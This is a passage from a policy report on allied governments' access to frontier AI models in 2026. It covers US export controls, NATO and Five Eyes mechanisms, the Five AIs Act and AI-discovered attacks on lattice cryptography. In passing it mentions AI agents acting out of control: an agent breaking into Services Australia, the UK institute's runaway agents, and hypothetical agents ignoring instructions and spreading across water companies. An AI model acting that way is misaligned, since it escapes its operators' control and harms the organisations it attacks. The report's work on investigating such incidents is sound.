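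TNW suggested that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. The early evidence was discouraging. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. This time OpenAI would be refusing too, though the Cabinet Office had just cited its cooperation as reassurance.

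### Could an agreement have prevented the cut-off?

In June 2026 the allies had treaties covering secrets but none covering AI models, so the problem may simply have been the lack of an agreement. The German Marshall Fund's analysis proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they do damage. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The UKUSA Agreement, under which members share intercepts by default, is a loose precedent.

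An agreement like that would probably have made some difference. If the Commerce Department had been required to consult London before cutting off a British government institute, someone would have had to raise the matter before the letter went out, or soon afterwards. Kessler's testimony suggests that nobody had to. With such a requirement, the UK institute might have been on the list of exempt organisations by 26 June, perhaps earlier.

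Preventing the cut-off altogether is much less plausible. Lutnick invoked national security, and governments rarely sign away their freedom to act on that ground, so any realistic agreement would have contained an exception wide enough for his letter. Existing policy did not restrain him either. The administration had a programme to promote exports of American AI, and Dean Ball, one of its former advisers, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the ban showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision-makers. The NSA lost some of its access even though it is part of the US government.

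A treaty between governments would also not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 unless Washington was prepared to compel Anthropic to supply it. The governments could agree that CAISI would run British tests and send back the results. Britain would still get some findings, but its ministers would depend on American testers for what was meant to be a second opinion. The arrangement might also waste the skill of the British institute, which Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by TNW, thinks has more overall capacity than CAISI.

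A narrower deal looks more useful. Each ally could name a few testers in advance, and the developer could give them separate accounts that keep working when it withdraws a model from customers. The American government would agree not to close those accounts without giving a reason. Lutnick's exemption of named organisations shows that the legal form exists, and separate accounts would remove the practical problem that forced Anthropic to cut off everybody. The Americans would still worry about stolen passwords, so the list would have to be short. It would not have to follow the membership of Five Eyes or NATO, and leaving out Singapore's testers would be a waste.

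Washington would still need a reason to agree. The German Marshall Fund's analysis points out that the United States cannot run credible controls on frontier AI without countries that hold key parts of the chip supply chain, and it names Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. None of the four is in Five Eyes, so the allies with the most to offer in exchange for a model are outside the United States' oldest intelligence-sharing alliance.

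## NATO and the Ankara summit of July 2026

NATO's leaders left access to frontier models out of the declaration from their Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July 2026, although the alliance seemed a promising place to bargain over it. The four countries whose role in the chip supply chain gives them something to trade are all NATO members (Germany and the Netherlands) or partners (Japan and South Korea). The summit was also well timed, coming a week after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models.

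### What the leaders agreed

The allies had disagreed about access for months. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes European governments demanding models that only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate at first. They had good reason to want them, because Mythos had found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours in an American government test. Jeanne Shaheen, a US senator, planned to attend partly to reassure allies that Washington would not "alienate them" over AI. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, was not sending anyone. A department spokesperson said every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", although allied countries had just spent 18 days without some of them.

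An official correctly predicted that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* has six paragraphs. In half a sentence, the leaders report that they are "adopting powerful AI models", next to a plan for a shared "warfighting cloud". They present AI as something to buy, like the $50 billion of new equipment announced in the paragraph before. They mention cyber once, as an asset that complements nuclear weapons, conventional forces and missile defence. They wrote nothing about who may use an American model, who should test it, or what the allies would do if it caused harm.

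Before the summit, Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy work, said that allies avoid formal discussion of topics on which they lack consensus and that she expected them to talk about AI on the sidelines instead, according to The Next Web. CSIS's *The NATO Ankara Summit* likewise acknowledges that communiqués often avoid contentious questions because 32 allies have to agree on them. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) says the European allies' unspoken aims included avoiding a public argument with the United States. Dublin City University's *Don’t Look Back in Ankara* points to the near silence on the American operation against Iran, another subject that divided the allies.

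Tiirmaa-Klaar's explanation is plausible, but there are more ordinary ones. The declaration was short, and most of it covered military spending and Ukraine. All 32 allies had also agreed on the text early, as RUSI's *NATO 3.0 to Emerge at Ankara Summit Amid Fragile Unity* notes, and by the time they met, the end of the controls had made the dispute less urgent. The declaration is also not a record of what anyone said over dinner. Still, if an American model caused an emergency, access to it would be one of the first things the allies had to discuss, and they had just shown their reluctance to discuss it formally.

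### Calling the allies together

A member that wanted NATO's help would probably first ask for consultations under Article 4, which covers threats to any ally's territory, independence or security. The member does not have to prove an attack to bring the matter to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, where every ally has a seat. The Council can meet at short notice because all 32 governments keep permanent delegations in Brussels.

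Members used Article 4 nine times between 1949 and September 2025, according to NATO's list, and never over a cyberattack or AI. CEPA's *A Neglected Younger Sibling*, written after the first seven, found that all of them arose from the Russian threat or from Turkish fears about the Middle East. Poland and Estonia made the next two requests in September 2025, after Russian drones and fighter jets entered their airspace. An AI emergency would therefore be a new kind of case, but the article's wording is broad enough to allow it, and CEPA notes that allies have come to apply it to terrorism and organised crime.

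The Council usually meets quickly, but a decision may take much longer. Estonia got its meeting four days after the jets crossed its border. Türkiye consulted the allies on 3 October 2012, when Syrian shells killed five civilians, but did not ask for Patriot air defence missiles until 21 November. In February 2003, when Türkiye feared attack during the coming war in Iraq, Belgium, France and Germany delayed defensive planning because they thought it would mean accepting the war as inevitable. After six days, the other allies bypassed France by moving the decision to a defence committee on which it did not sit. NATO has since abolished that committee.

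The most recent test came in November 2026, when missiles fell in south-eastern Poland on the 20th. The Council held an extraordinary meeting on the 23rd, according to Rzeczpospolita's *NATO reaguje na rosyjski incydent. Polska chce myśliwców F-35 i AWACS* (2026). Poland had planned to invoke Article 4 but settled for this less formal meeting. The secretary general's office had been urging members to use the article sparingly, for fear that frequent use would make it meaningless, according to sources cited in Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026). That advice could make a government hesitate to invoke it over an AI incident, which may look minor on the first day. But the Polish case shows that a member can get the allies to meet without invoking the article.

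The allies found it harder to agree. On 1 December NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said there was "no consensus" on Polish calls to shoot down approaching Russian missiles over Ukraine (ABC News, *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO*, 2026). NATO's top commander had meanwhile sent a surveillance plane and was considering what else to deploy. The allies took three days to consult, and the commander could act within his existing powers, but after eleven days they still had no common policy on the new question, and most questions in an AI emergency would be new.

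Poland did the technical work in the Polish case itself. Kommersant described two missiles and a drone on 25 November. By 1 December the count was three missiles, and Polish prosecutors had identified them as Kh-101 cruise missiles from a plant in Dubna, Russia. They needed no one's permission because the wreckage was in Poland. After an AI incident, the equivalent evidence might be logs on a company's servers in California, and a vote of the Council would not oblige the company to hand them over.

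The United States has never promised to consult before it acts. When the allies adopted a resolution on political consultation in 1954, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, accepted it with the reservation that if an emergency came suddenly, acting would matter more than talking. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 fits that view. Britain or Canada could have taken the letter to the Council as a threat to its security, but it would have been complaining about the ally whose goodwill it needed to get the models back.

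### Where the evidence and the experts would come from

NATO's intelligence staff, the Joint Intelligence and Security Division, has combined civilian and military analysts at the Brussels headquarters since 2017. NATO has some surveillance aircraft and drones of its own, but they would not help establish what an AI agent did. The division would depend on whatever the members' agencies chose to send, and each agency would keep control over its own reports. For example, a Latvian report of strange network traffic and a Spanish report of a stolen password may only make sense side by side. The division's analysts could make that connection, but they cannot demand the raw evidence behind either report.

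NATO also offers several kinds of practical help. They differ in who may ask and in whose experts answer.

| Service | Who may ask | Who supplies the experts | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber rapid reaction teams | Members; partners with the Council's approval | NATO specialists, plus national experts | Little public record |
| Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability | Members facing a serious cyberattack | Other members, voluntarily | Little public record |
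| Integrated Cyber Defence Centre | Mainly NATO's own commanders | NATO bodies, members and industry | Created to monitor threats, not to answer requests |
| Euro-Atlantic Disaster Response Coordination Centre | Members and partners | Any country that answers the request | Many disasters since 1998 |
| Reach-back service for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents | Mainly NATO's commanders and members | A centre in the Czech Republic and outside institutes | Little public record |

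NATO's 2012 plan for the rapid reaction teams described a permanent core of six specialists, joined by others whose skills suited the attack. Under the virtual scheme, which NATO leaders launched at their Vilnius summit in July 2023, specialists from one member country help those in another remotely. In July 2024, the leaders agreed to create the defence centre at NATO's military headquarters in Mons, Belgium, to warn commanders about threats in cyberspace, including threats to the privately owned infrastructure that armed forces rely on.

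A good cyber team could do much of the first day's work in an AI emergency. It could find how an intruder got in, shut it out and preserve the victim's records. At Services Australia, such a team might have spotted the agent months before OpenAI reported it. It could not have explained why the agent broke in, because that requires the model and people used to testing it. Canada, France and the United Kingdom have such people in their AI institutes and could offer them to an ally through the virtual scheme. But the request will probably go to malware specialists unless the institutes are already on the list.

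Albania's experience in 2022 gives some idea of how this works in practice. On 15 July, hackers working for Iran knocked out many of the Albanian government's online services. Albania had belonged to NATO since 2009, but Microsoft and the FBI led much of the investigation. They found that the intruders had first got into the network about 14 months earlier. NATO's most visible contribution was the Council's declaration of solidarity on 8 September, 55 days after the attack. The allies acknowledged that Albania and some other members had blamed Iran, but they did not announce a finding of their own.

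That was a respectable result, since a small country gained the public backing of a large alliance against a hostile state. But the evidence came from an American company and an American agency, and Albania did not need NATO to reach either. The case predates the virtual scheme and the defence centre, so NATO might do more today. It has also sent small teams of advisers on hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war, to two members, Montenegro in 2019 and Lithuania in 2021.

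### Disaster relief and scientific advice

A fair assessment of NATO should include its disaster centre as well as its military and cyber staff. The Euro-Atlantic Disaster Response Coordination Centre has matched requests for help with offers since 1998. An affected country lists what it needs, the centre sends the list to members and partners, and each decides what to offer. The allies do not have to agree on a common position, so one reluctant government cannot delay the others.

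Rich and poor countries have both used it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the United States asked for help and NATO flew in about 190 tonnes of supplies. Türkiye sent its request on the day of the February 2023 earthquake. More than 1,400 emergency workers came from over twenty allies and partners, including Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO. Most were civilians, such as search teams and medical staff.

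A request for help in an AI emergency could work in much the same way. A government might ask for three people who can read an agent's transcripts, a week of computing time, and a contact at the developer who can be reached at night. The centre's staff may not know who could supply these, but that would be easy to fix. The centre already keeps an inventory of what countries could send after a chemical, biological or radiological attack, and this could be extended to cover AI. A request sent to dozens of governments must also leave out secret information, which is a bigger limitation. And because the centre coordinates help and has no role in judging evidence, the experts it found would still need somewhere to work and somebody to report to.

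The reach-back service comes closer to joint analysis. An officer who finds a suspicious powder can send his readings and questions to NATO's specialist centre in Vyškov, in the Czech Republic, which can consult military and civilian institutes elsewhere. Distance would matter even less for an AI model, since testers can work from anywhere with a connection and permission. NATO could copy the arrangement for AI by agreeing in advance which institutes will answer which questions, and at what level of secrecy.

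The copy would not work as well as the original. Sarin has the same properties in every laboratory and chemists have studied it for decades, whereas a frontier model may behave differently when a test is repeated, and its developer can alter it overnight. A defence laboratory can also keep its own samples of a dangerous chemical, but even the UK AI Security Institute, one of the best testers in any allied government, had no access to Mythos 5 for part of June. A list of experts would save hours, but those experts would have nothing to examine without an agreement with the developers.

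### NATO's own use of AI

By the end of 2026, NATO was using AI on a large scale. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir, links NATO's command systems and uses AI to help staff work with their data. NATO declared it technically complete on 22 June, after a year of testing, including several exercises. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system supports any AI model, with examples so far from France's Mistral and America's Meta, and that NATO's security board has approved it for the classified network.

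This approval could help NATO test a model with details from an intercepted message, which the civilian institutes would struggle to do. If NATO runs some models inside its classified network, as the approval suggests, an analyst there could enter those details without showing them to the developer. The June controls covered only Anthropic's two models, so they gave NATO no reason to stop using Mistral's or Meta's.

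But this advantage would be useful mainly if the suspect model were on the network. Maven is also a tool for running military operations, and its accreditation does not equip it for experiments on AI models. Staff officers who use Maven to summarise reports have little reason to learn how to remove a model's safeguards or rerun a suspicious task.

The arrangement with OpenAI is more relevant to cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, describes how the company gives NATO's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models through the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. Access comes through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders who review code, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month, counting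 both input and output. This total measures the volume of use and not how many attacks were stopped.

Better evidence of the models' value comes from civilian agencies in the same programme. ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for the EU's institutions, reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models, including OpenAI's. Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% as real. Poland's national response team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's operating system for network equipment. The team's researchers directed the work, checked the findings on real systems, and confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks they had seen.

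These tools would be useful on the first day of an emergency. If an agent were moving from one water company to the next, defenders with Daybreak might find the flaw it was exploiting and test a repair before the agent reached another company. They could do this without knowing why the agent was acting that way, but being a heavy user does not qualify anyone to work out the cause. An airline may fly the same aircraft every day, but after a crash it still needs the manufacturer's records and trained investigators.

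NATO's reliance on the models could make an investigation harder. If an OpenAI model were suspected, NATO would be investigating one of its own suppliers and might have to switch off a tool its defenders were using against the attack. Dylan Browne, who runs the communications agency, told Zorz's readers that NATO expects using the models to help it "evaluate competing solutions". A second supplier would let the defenders keep working but would not give NATO the first supplier's logs.

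People who build agents themselves are the most likely to develop an investigator's skills, because someone who has watched her own agent ignore an instruction will have a better idea of what to look for in another. At the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, participants used Daybreak to build and test agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, a separate body from the one in Mons, ran the exercise. To test the alliance's readiness for an AI emergency, the organisers could let one agent go wrong without warning and ask the other teams to find out why.

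Senior officials seem aware that such practice is missing. At NATO's cyber conference on 18 November, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the alliance's assistant secretary general for cyber, called for realistic exercises in information-sharing and "surge support", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). He also spoke of the need to withstand disruption to AI tools. At the same event, NATO acknowledged that it increasingly depends on civilian and commercial systems outside military control, a category that also includes the AI models.

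### Partners in the Pacific and neighbours in Brussels

Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea are NATO's Indo-Pacific partners. Their leaders first attended a NATO summit together in Madrid in 2022, and in 2024 NATO and the four countries agreed on joint projects that included cyber defence and AI. South Korea joined the Tallinn centre in 2022. NATO's annual report for 2025 describes close work with the four partners, chiefly on industrial capacity.

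Four of the ten members of the institute network are in NATO. Including NATO's four partners raises the figure to seven, because Australia, Japan and South Korea also belong to the network. By comparison, five of the ten belong to either NATO or Five Eyes. NATO and the four partners together also include all of Five Eyes. Only the EU, Kenya and Singapore would be missing from the network, though losing Singapore and the EU would still be serious.

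Partners have fewer rights than members. Only members can invoke Article 4, so Albanese could not have used it to convene the Council over the Services Australia breach. He could have asked for a rapid reaction team, but under the 2012 rules the Council would have had to approve it, and any of the 32 members could have refused. Japan's 2010 agreement with NATO on protecting classified information makes it possible to share secret documents, but Japan still receives only what the originators and the allies decide to release.

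A government that needs to act quickly might do better to bypass the Council. Australia can reach Washington and London directly through Five Eyes, and Japan and South Korea have their own alliances with the United States. For these three countries, NATO's main advantage would be access to many European governments at once, which matters most if the harm is spreading through Europe.

The European Union is a harder case, though its main institutions are in the same city as NATO's headquarters. The two organisations meet often. EU representatives joined allies, partners and industry at a symposium on Russia's hybrid activities in Bucharest in October 2026 (NATO, 2026). Radmila Shekerinska, NATO's deputy secretary general, said in September that NATO works closely with the EU on cyber defence (The Brussels Times, *NATO steps up on cyber defence, partnering with EU and tech giants*, 2026). The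 NATO and EU cyber response teams have had an arrangement for exchanging technical information since February 2016.

NATO and the EU share secret documents much less freely because of a long-standing dispute over Cyprus. The two organisations signed an agreement on protecting each other's classified information in 2003, and Cyprus joined the EU the following year. Cyprus has no security agreement with NATO, and Türkiye, which does not recognise its government, has opposed letting it receive NATO secrets. A classified paper sent to the EU as a whole could reach Cyprus, so NATO has been cautious about sending any. The dispute would still be an obstacle at the start of an AI emergency.

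OpenAI does not have this difficulty, because it supplies models to both NATO's communications agency and ENISA under the same programme and could warn both about a flaw in the same afternoon. The two bodies could then compare unclassified technical details, such as the address of a server the attackers were using. Comparing a secret report with a developer's confidential one would be much harder. For example, the European Commission's AI Office might hold the developer's account of what its model did, while NATO's analysts held an intercepted message about who was behind the attack. An official in Paris or Berlin who deals with both organisations might be the first person able to ask for both pieces of information.

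## The Five AIs Act and the cost of a military remit

NATO and Five Eyes would both have to fit an AI emergency into arrangements that governments made for other purposes, but the US Congress had a chance to write something new. In November 2023 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Mike Gallagher and the Democrat Ro Khanna, introduced the Five AIs Act, which would have created a working group on AI for the Five Eyes countries. A shorter version became law in December 2024 as section 1087 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, one of the annual laws that set policy for the American armed forces. Neither text mentions AI emergencies or joint analysis, but comparing the drafts shows how legislators narrowed the group's purpose.

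### From the Five Eyes to any ally

The House bill lapsed, but its text is still available in an online archive of AI laws, as AGORA's *H. R. 6425 (Five Eyes countries AI initiative)* (2023). The U.S. Senate's *Five AIs Act 2024* (2024), which Jacky Rosen and Ted Budd introduced in May 2024, is almost identical. Under both bills, the Secretary of Defense would have set up the group with the Director of National Intelligence.

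A New York congressman then moved the idea into the defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36* (LaLota, 2024) replaced the Five Eyes countries with "allies and partners" and left out the intelligence director. This was sensible, because most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has gone through the yearly defence bill, according to Lawfare. Using that bill made a military remit even more likely, although the original sponsors had also put the Secretary of Defense in charge.

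The House and Senate defence bills contained identical provisions for such a group, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions*. If those provisions still used LaLota's wording, the negotiators who merged the two bills made the last cuts to it. The enacted text is in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1087*.

| Clause | Five AIs Act | LaLota's amendment | Section 1087 |
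|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | Secretary of Defense, with the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Defense | Secretary of Defense, who may use an existing group |
| Members | Five Eyes countries | Allies the Secretary selects | Allies selected through a process the Secretary sets up |
| Government uses of AI covered | Defence or intelligence | Defence | Defence |
| Risks of running several AI systems together | Yes | Yes | No |
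| Ethical frameworks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advice on export controls | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sharing results with other allies | Yes, where practicable | No | No |
| Control of technical data | Export laws of the country that produced it | Same | Same |
| Reports to Congress | A plan, then a report every six months | Same | None |
| End date, unless extended | 30 September 2028 | Same | Same |

The enacted law's membership rules suit an AI emergency better than those in the original bill, the Five AIs Act. The Secretary can invite France, Japan, Singapore or South Korea. Under the original bill, these countries would have had to wait for whatever the Five Eyes countries chose to share. The European Union might not qualify, because the law refers to "member countries".

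Dropping the intelligence director weakened the group, because it now has nobody who could settle a dispute with the CIA over releasing a report to an ally. The Secretary can still call on the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

The original bills also encouraged members of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council to take part. In that council, the American intelligence agencies' inspector general meets counterparts from the other four countries. Inspectors general are an unusual choice for advice on linking battlefield software, but they might be able to help explain why an AI system had failed. The council does not appear in the enacted law.

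Section 1087 ties most of the group's tasks to government use of AI "for operations in a defense context". The group is to compare the members' tools, help their systems work together, plan joint research, and test whether defence companies can adopt AI. These tasks concern governments' own use of AI, but in an emergency a government may be the victim of somebody else's system. OpenAI's agent at Services Australia was a company's research tool, so the group would have had no obvious reason to examine it. The Secretary can add other relevant activities, which leaves a little room to cover such cases.

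Two clauses could help in an emergency. One covers "multi-level security" for the data that AI systems use, which is relevant to combining a top secret message with an unclassified test result. The other requires the Secretary to try to leave each country in control of the technical data it produces. If that worked, Britain could pass its own test results to Singapore without asking Washington. This clause would not have protected Britain from the June 2026 export controls, because those applied to American models, not British data.

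### No public sign of a meeting

The Secretary had 90 days to set up the group, a deadline that passed in March 2025. There is no public sign that he did so or that the group has met. That proves little, since the law lets him designate a similar existing group and does not require him to tell anyone. Under the Five AIs Act, he would have had to send Congress a plan within 60 days and then report twice a year.

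If the Pentagon designated an existing group, a likely candidate would be the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum of 16 defence institutions founded in 2020. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) describes the forum's eleventh meeting, on 25 June 2025, as an exchange of examples and lessons on putting AI to use. The office's account does not mention section 1087 or emergencies.

This kind of silence is not unusual. Congress told the Pentagon to create the AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior officials, by 1 April 2026. At the end of June, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, had found no public material showing whether it existed, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. The paper warns that such committees can become "a box-checking exercise" unless their members put time into them.

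The Five Eyes defence ministries have pursued much of the original idea without the law. On 8 May 2026 their digital chiefs finished a summit in Washington on Project Arcadia, a shared platform for AI and military data. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, says in *Forging the Digital Battlespace* (2026) that the aim is to give commanders in all five countries the same picture of events. The platform might one day carry evidence about an AI emergency between defence ministries, but the announcement does not mention civilian institutes using it.

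### Looking for an adversary

A military remit could lead analysts to look for enemies and miss accidents. The sponsors' reasons for the Five AIs Act partly support this worry. Gallagher wanted to stop the Chinese Communist Party from weaponising AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence*. In *Rosen, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase AI Collaboration* (Office of Senator Jacky Rosen, 2024), Rosen spoke of staying ahead of adversaries and Budd of Chinese attacks on critical infrastructure. Their concerns were reasonable, but these statements don't cover a system that does harm with no enemy behind it.

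The disappearance of the safety clause may not have the same explanation. The clause covered only the risks of operating several AI systems together, which are a small part of AI safety. The negotiators also cut the reports to Congress and the advice on export controls, so they may simply have wanted a shorter section.

Better evidence comes from the Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026. Basumallik and colleagues quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. An analyst in a department that ranks the risks this way may be slower to suspect that the department's own system is at fault. The Pentagon has also been slow to staff the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI, which had filled three of its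 ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

A defence body can still study accidents. Air forces investigate their own crashes, and Congress told the AI Futures Steering Committee to work on the governance and risks of advanced AI as well as on what adversaries might do with it. Whether the group studies accidents depends on its mandate, and section 1087 does not instruct it to investigate failures.

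### Publishing the findings

Defence analysts would probably find it harder than civilian analysts to publish what they learned. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence (2026) reports that an internal Pentagon memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission. The pilot programme is meant to speed up classification and declassification decisions with AI. The UK AI Security Institute, by comparison, published an account of its runaway agents within seven days.

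The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute was describing its own test and had no secret source to protect. The Five Eyes cyber agencies also publish advice regularly, despite their intelligence ties. Secret sources and slow release procedures seem to hinder publication more than a defence mandate does.

Congress's existing rule on autonomous weapons offers a partial remedy. When the Pentagon waives its policy on these weapons, it must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reasons, with any classified details in an annex. A similar rule for AI emergencies would force someone to write the releasable version early. The deadline would need to be much shorter, and the notice would have to reach hospitals and water companies as well as the committees.

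### Whether companies would help

The clearest sign of trouble between a developer and the Pentagon is the dispute with Anthropic that came to a head in February 2026. Louise Marie Hurel's RUSI analysis of frontier model access traces it to disagreement over using models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore probably scrutinize any request for logs from a Pentagon-led group.

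Other companies have been eager to work with defence bodies. The Pentagon has committed about $800 million to contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in 2026 it signed agreements with seven AI companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). OpenAI has also supplied its models to NATO, as Tucker reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026). Hurel points out that giving the US government early access can bring a developer a commercial advantage.

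These deals show that companies will sell to armed forces. It is less clear whether a company would give a military customer the records of its own model's misbehaviour, since the customer might then cancel a contract. But civilian bodies can have the same problem. Hurel writes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company with something to hide may prefer a body that can neither fine it nor drop it as a supplier, which favours an institute like Britain's.

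There is less evidence about individual researchers. Some may object to military work, while others may welcome the chance to help defend their country. A military remit could therefore change who volunteers without greatly reducing how many do.

### How a warning sounds abroad

A warning from a military group may also sound like an accusation, or even a threat. Suppose a Pentagon-led group announced that a Chinese model had helped someone attack a power grid. The fiscal 2026 defence act already bans government use of AI products from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so officials in Beijing could easily dismiss the warning as part of a commercial or military campaign. They might then refuse to help find the attacker, or suspect that the Americans were preparing a response.

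Countries outside the rivalry would also have to decide how far to trust the warning. Hurel notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A government in one of these places would want to check a warning about such a model before switching the model off. This would be easier if the warning came with a test its own experts could repeat.

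This drawback has the least evidence behind it. A civilian label might help only a little, because China is not in the institute network either and the American institute openly promotes US interests within it. But Singapore and Kenya are members, and a finding that their institutes had checked would be harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

### RUSI's argument about who decides

Hurel objects more broadly to what security scholars call securitisation. Officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures, and a small group then makes decisions outside the usual political debate. She accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but complains that a small group increasingly decides who may use the models, on terms that others cannot see.

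The classified threshold in the June executive order is good evidence for this, because a company or ally that disagreed with it would struggle to say why. Hurel also asks whether a cyber review needs all 30 days of early government access or whether that is merely "the period that proved negotiable". Outsiders cannot answer that without knowing what the reviewers do.

The export controls also fit her account, but they complicate the case against a military remit because they came from a civilian ministry. A group that included defence officials might have brought more people into the decision, including some who cared about keeping allies. Political leaders can limit who takes part in a decision by invoking national security, whichever department they use.

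She is also concerned that attention to frontier models may distract from basic protections such as secure logins. The June statement by the Five Eyes cyber agencies is a counterexample, since much of its advice was about such protections.

She also worries about capture, because a government can pressure companies one at a time when each negotiates access alone. A company just labelled a "supply chain risk" is in a weak position to refuse. Shared rules would give companies a common position to defend. They would also save time in an emergency, because a developer would already know which records to provide and who could read them.

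Hurel's remedy draws partly on the security world. She recommends established principles such as need-to-know, time limits and proportionality, and published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner. She acknowledges that setting standards is slow, and suggests agreeing minimum rules first. That seems feasible even for secret work, since a government can publish the procedure while keeping the evidence secret.

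### The case for using defence bodies

Supporters of a military remit can fairly reply that many AI emergencies would be security matters from the start. If a model helps someone attack a power grid or make a nerve agent, defence and intelligence staff know more about the likely attackers than most model testers do. They also have operations centres staffed through the night, secure rooms and, in some countries, legal powers to intercept communications. A civilian institute would take years to build these capabilities.

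The defence side also has the money. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that the NATO and Five Eyes allies "don't have the resources that we do", or the experience or scale. The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies could be especially useful if they put the right model on a classified network, where testers could safely use details from an intercepted message.

Civilian institutes have also moved towards security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US government gave CAISI a mandate that leans heavily towards national security. According to Hurel, some independent evaluators have followed. The British institute has still investigated an accident it had caused and published the results, so an interest in security does not have to reduce openness or work on loss of control.

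But Stanley was talking about military AI, and most of the Pentagon's effort goes into adopting models rather than investigating them. Congress has told the department to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses, but the framework is not due until June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that the definition of a major system excludes those with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research, where some of the most powerful models may be. The AI Futures Steering Committee has no staff or budget of its own.

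Stanley described American defence officials as coaching their partners, but in civilian model testing Britain is at least a match for the United States. A joint group of defence ministries would put the Americans in the lead and might exclude Britain's best testers unless the British government chose to send them. Section 1087 lets the Secretary decide which countries to invite but does not say whom those countries must send.

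## The encryption findings of November and December 2026

Between 30 November and 5 December 2026, governments had to respond to two sets of AI discoveries about encryption. Anthropic published one set and let an outside panel of cryptographers assess it. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the other privately to the US government, which warned the public without describing the findings. Open and secret assessments of urgent claims rarely happen at the same time with the same company involved in both.

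### What Anthropic published

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap, and lets a phone check who signed a software update. The common systems, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on calculations that today's computers cannot practically reverse but a large quantum computer could. NIST has therefore standardised replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattice problems.

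A lattice is a regular grid of points. An attacker sees a point slightly off the grid and has to work out which grid point it came from. This is easy on graph paper but seems to be extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. The NIST standards use structured lattices, which follow a repeating algebraic pattern. The pattern makes encryption more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit.

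Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way to exploit lattice cryptography. On 16 November Anthropic showed the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of outside cryptographers. It also told the US government before publishing, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, and CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

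The main result is a quantum algorithm whose running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. The standards build their lattices from blocks of size n and use k blocks at once. Ignoring smaller factors, the attack takes about n^(poly(k) · log n) steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k.

A simplified example shows why this matters to mathematicians. Suppose an old attack took 2^n steps and a new one took n^(log₂ n). Doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the old attack from 2^256 steps to 2^512, but the new one only from 2^64 to 2^81. Making the blocks bigger would add very little security.

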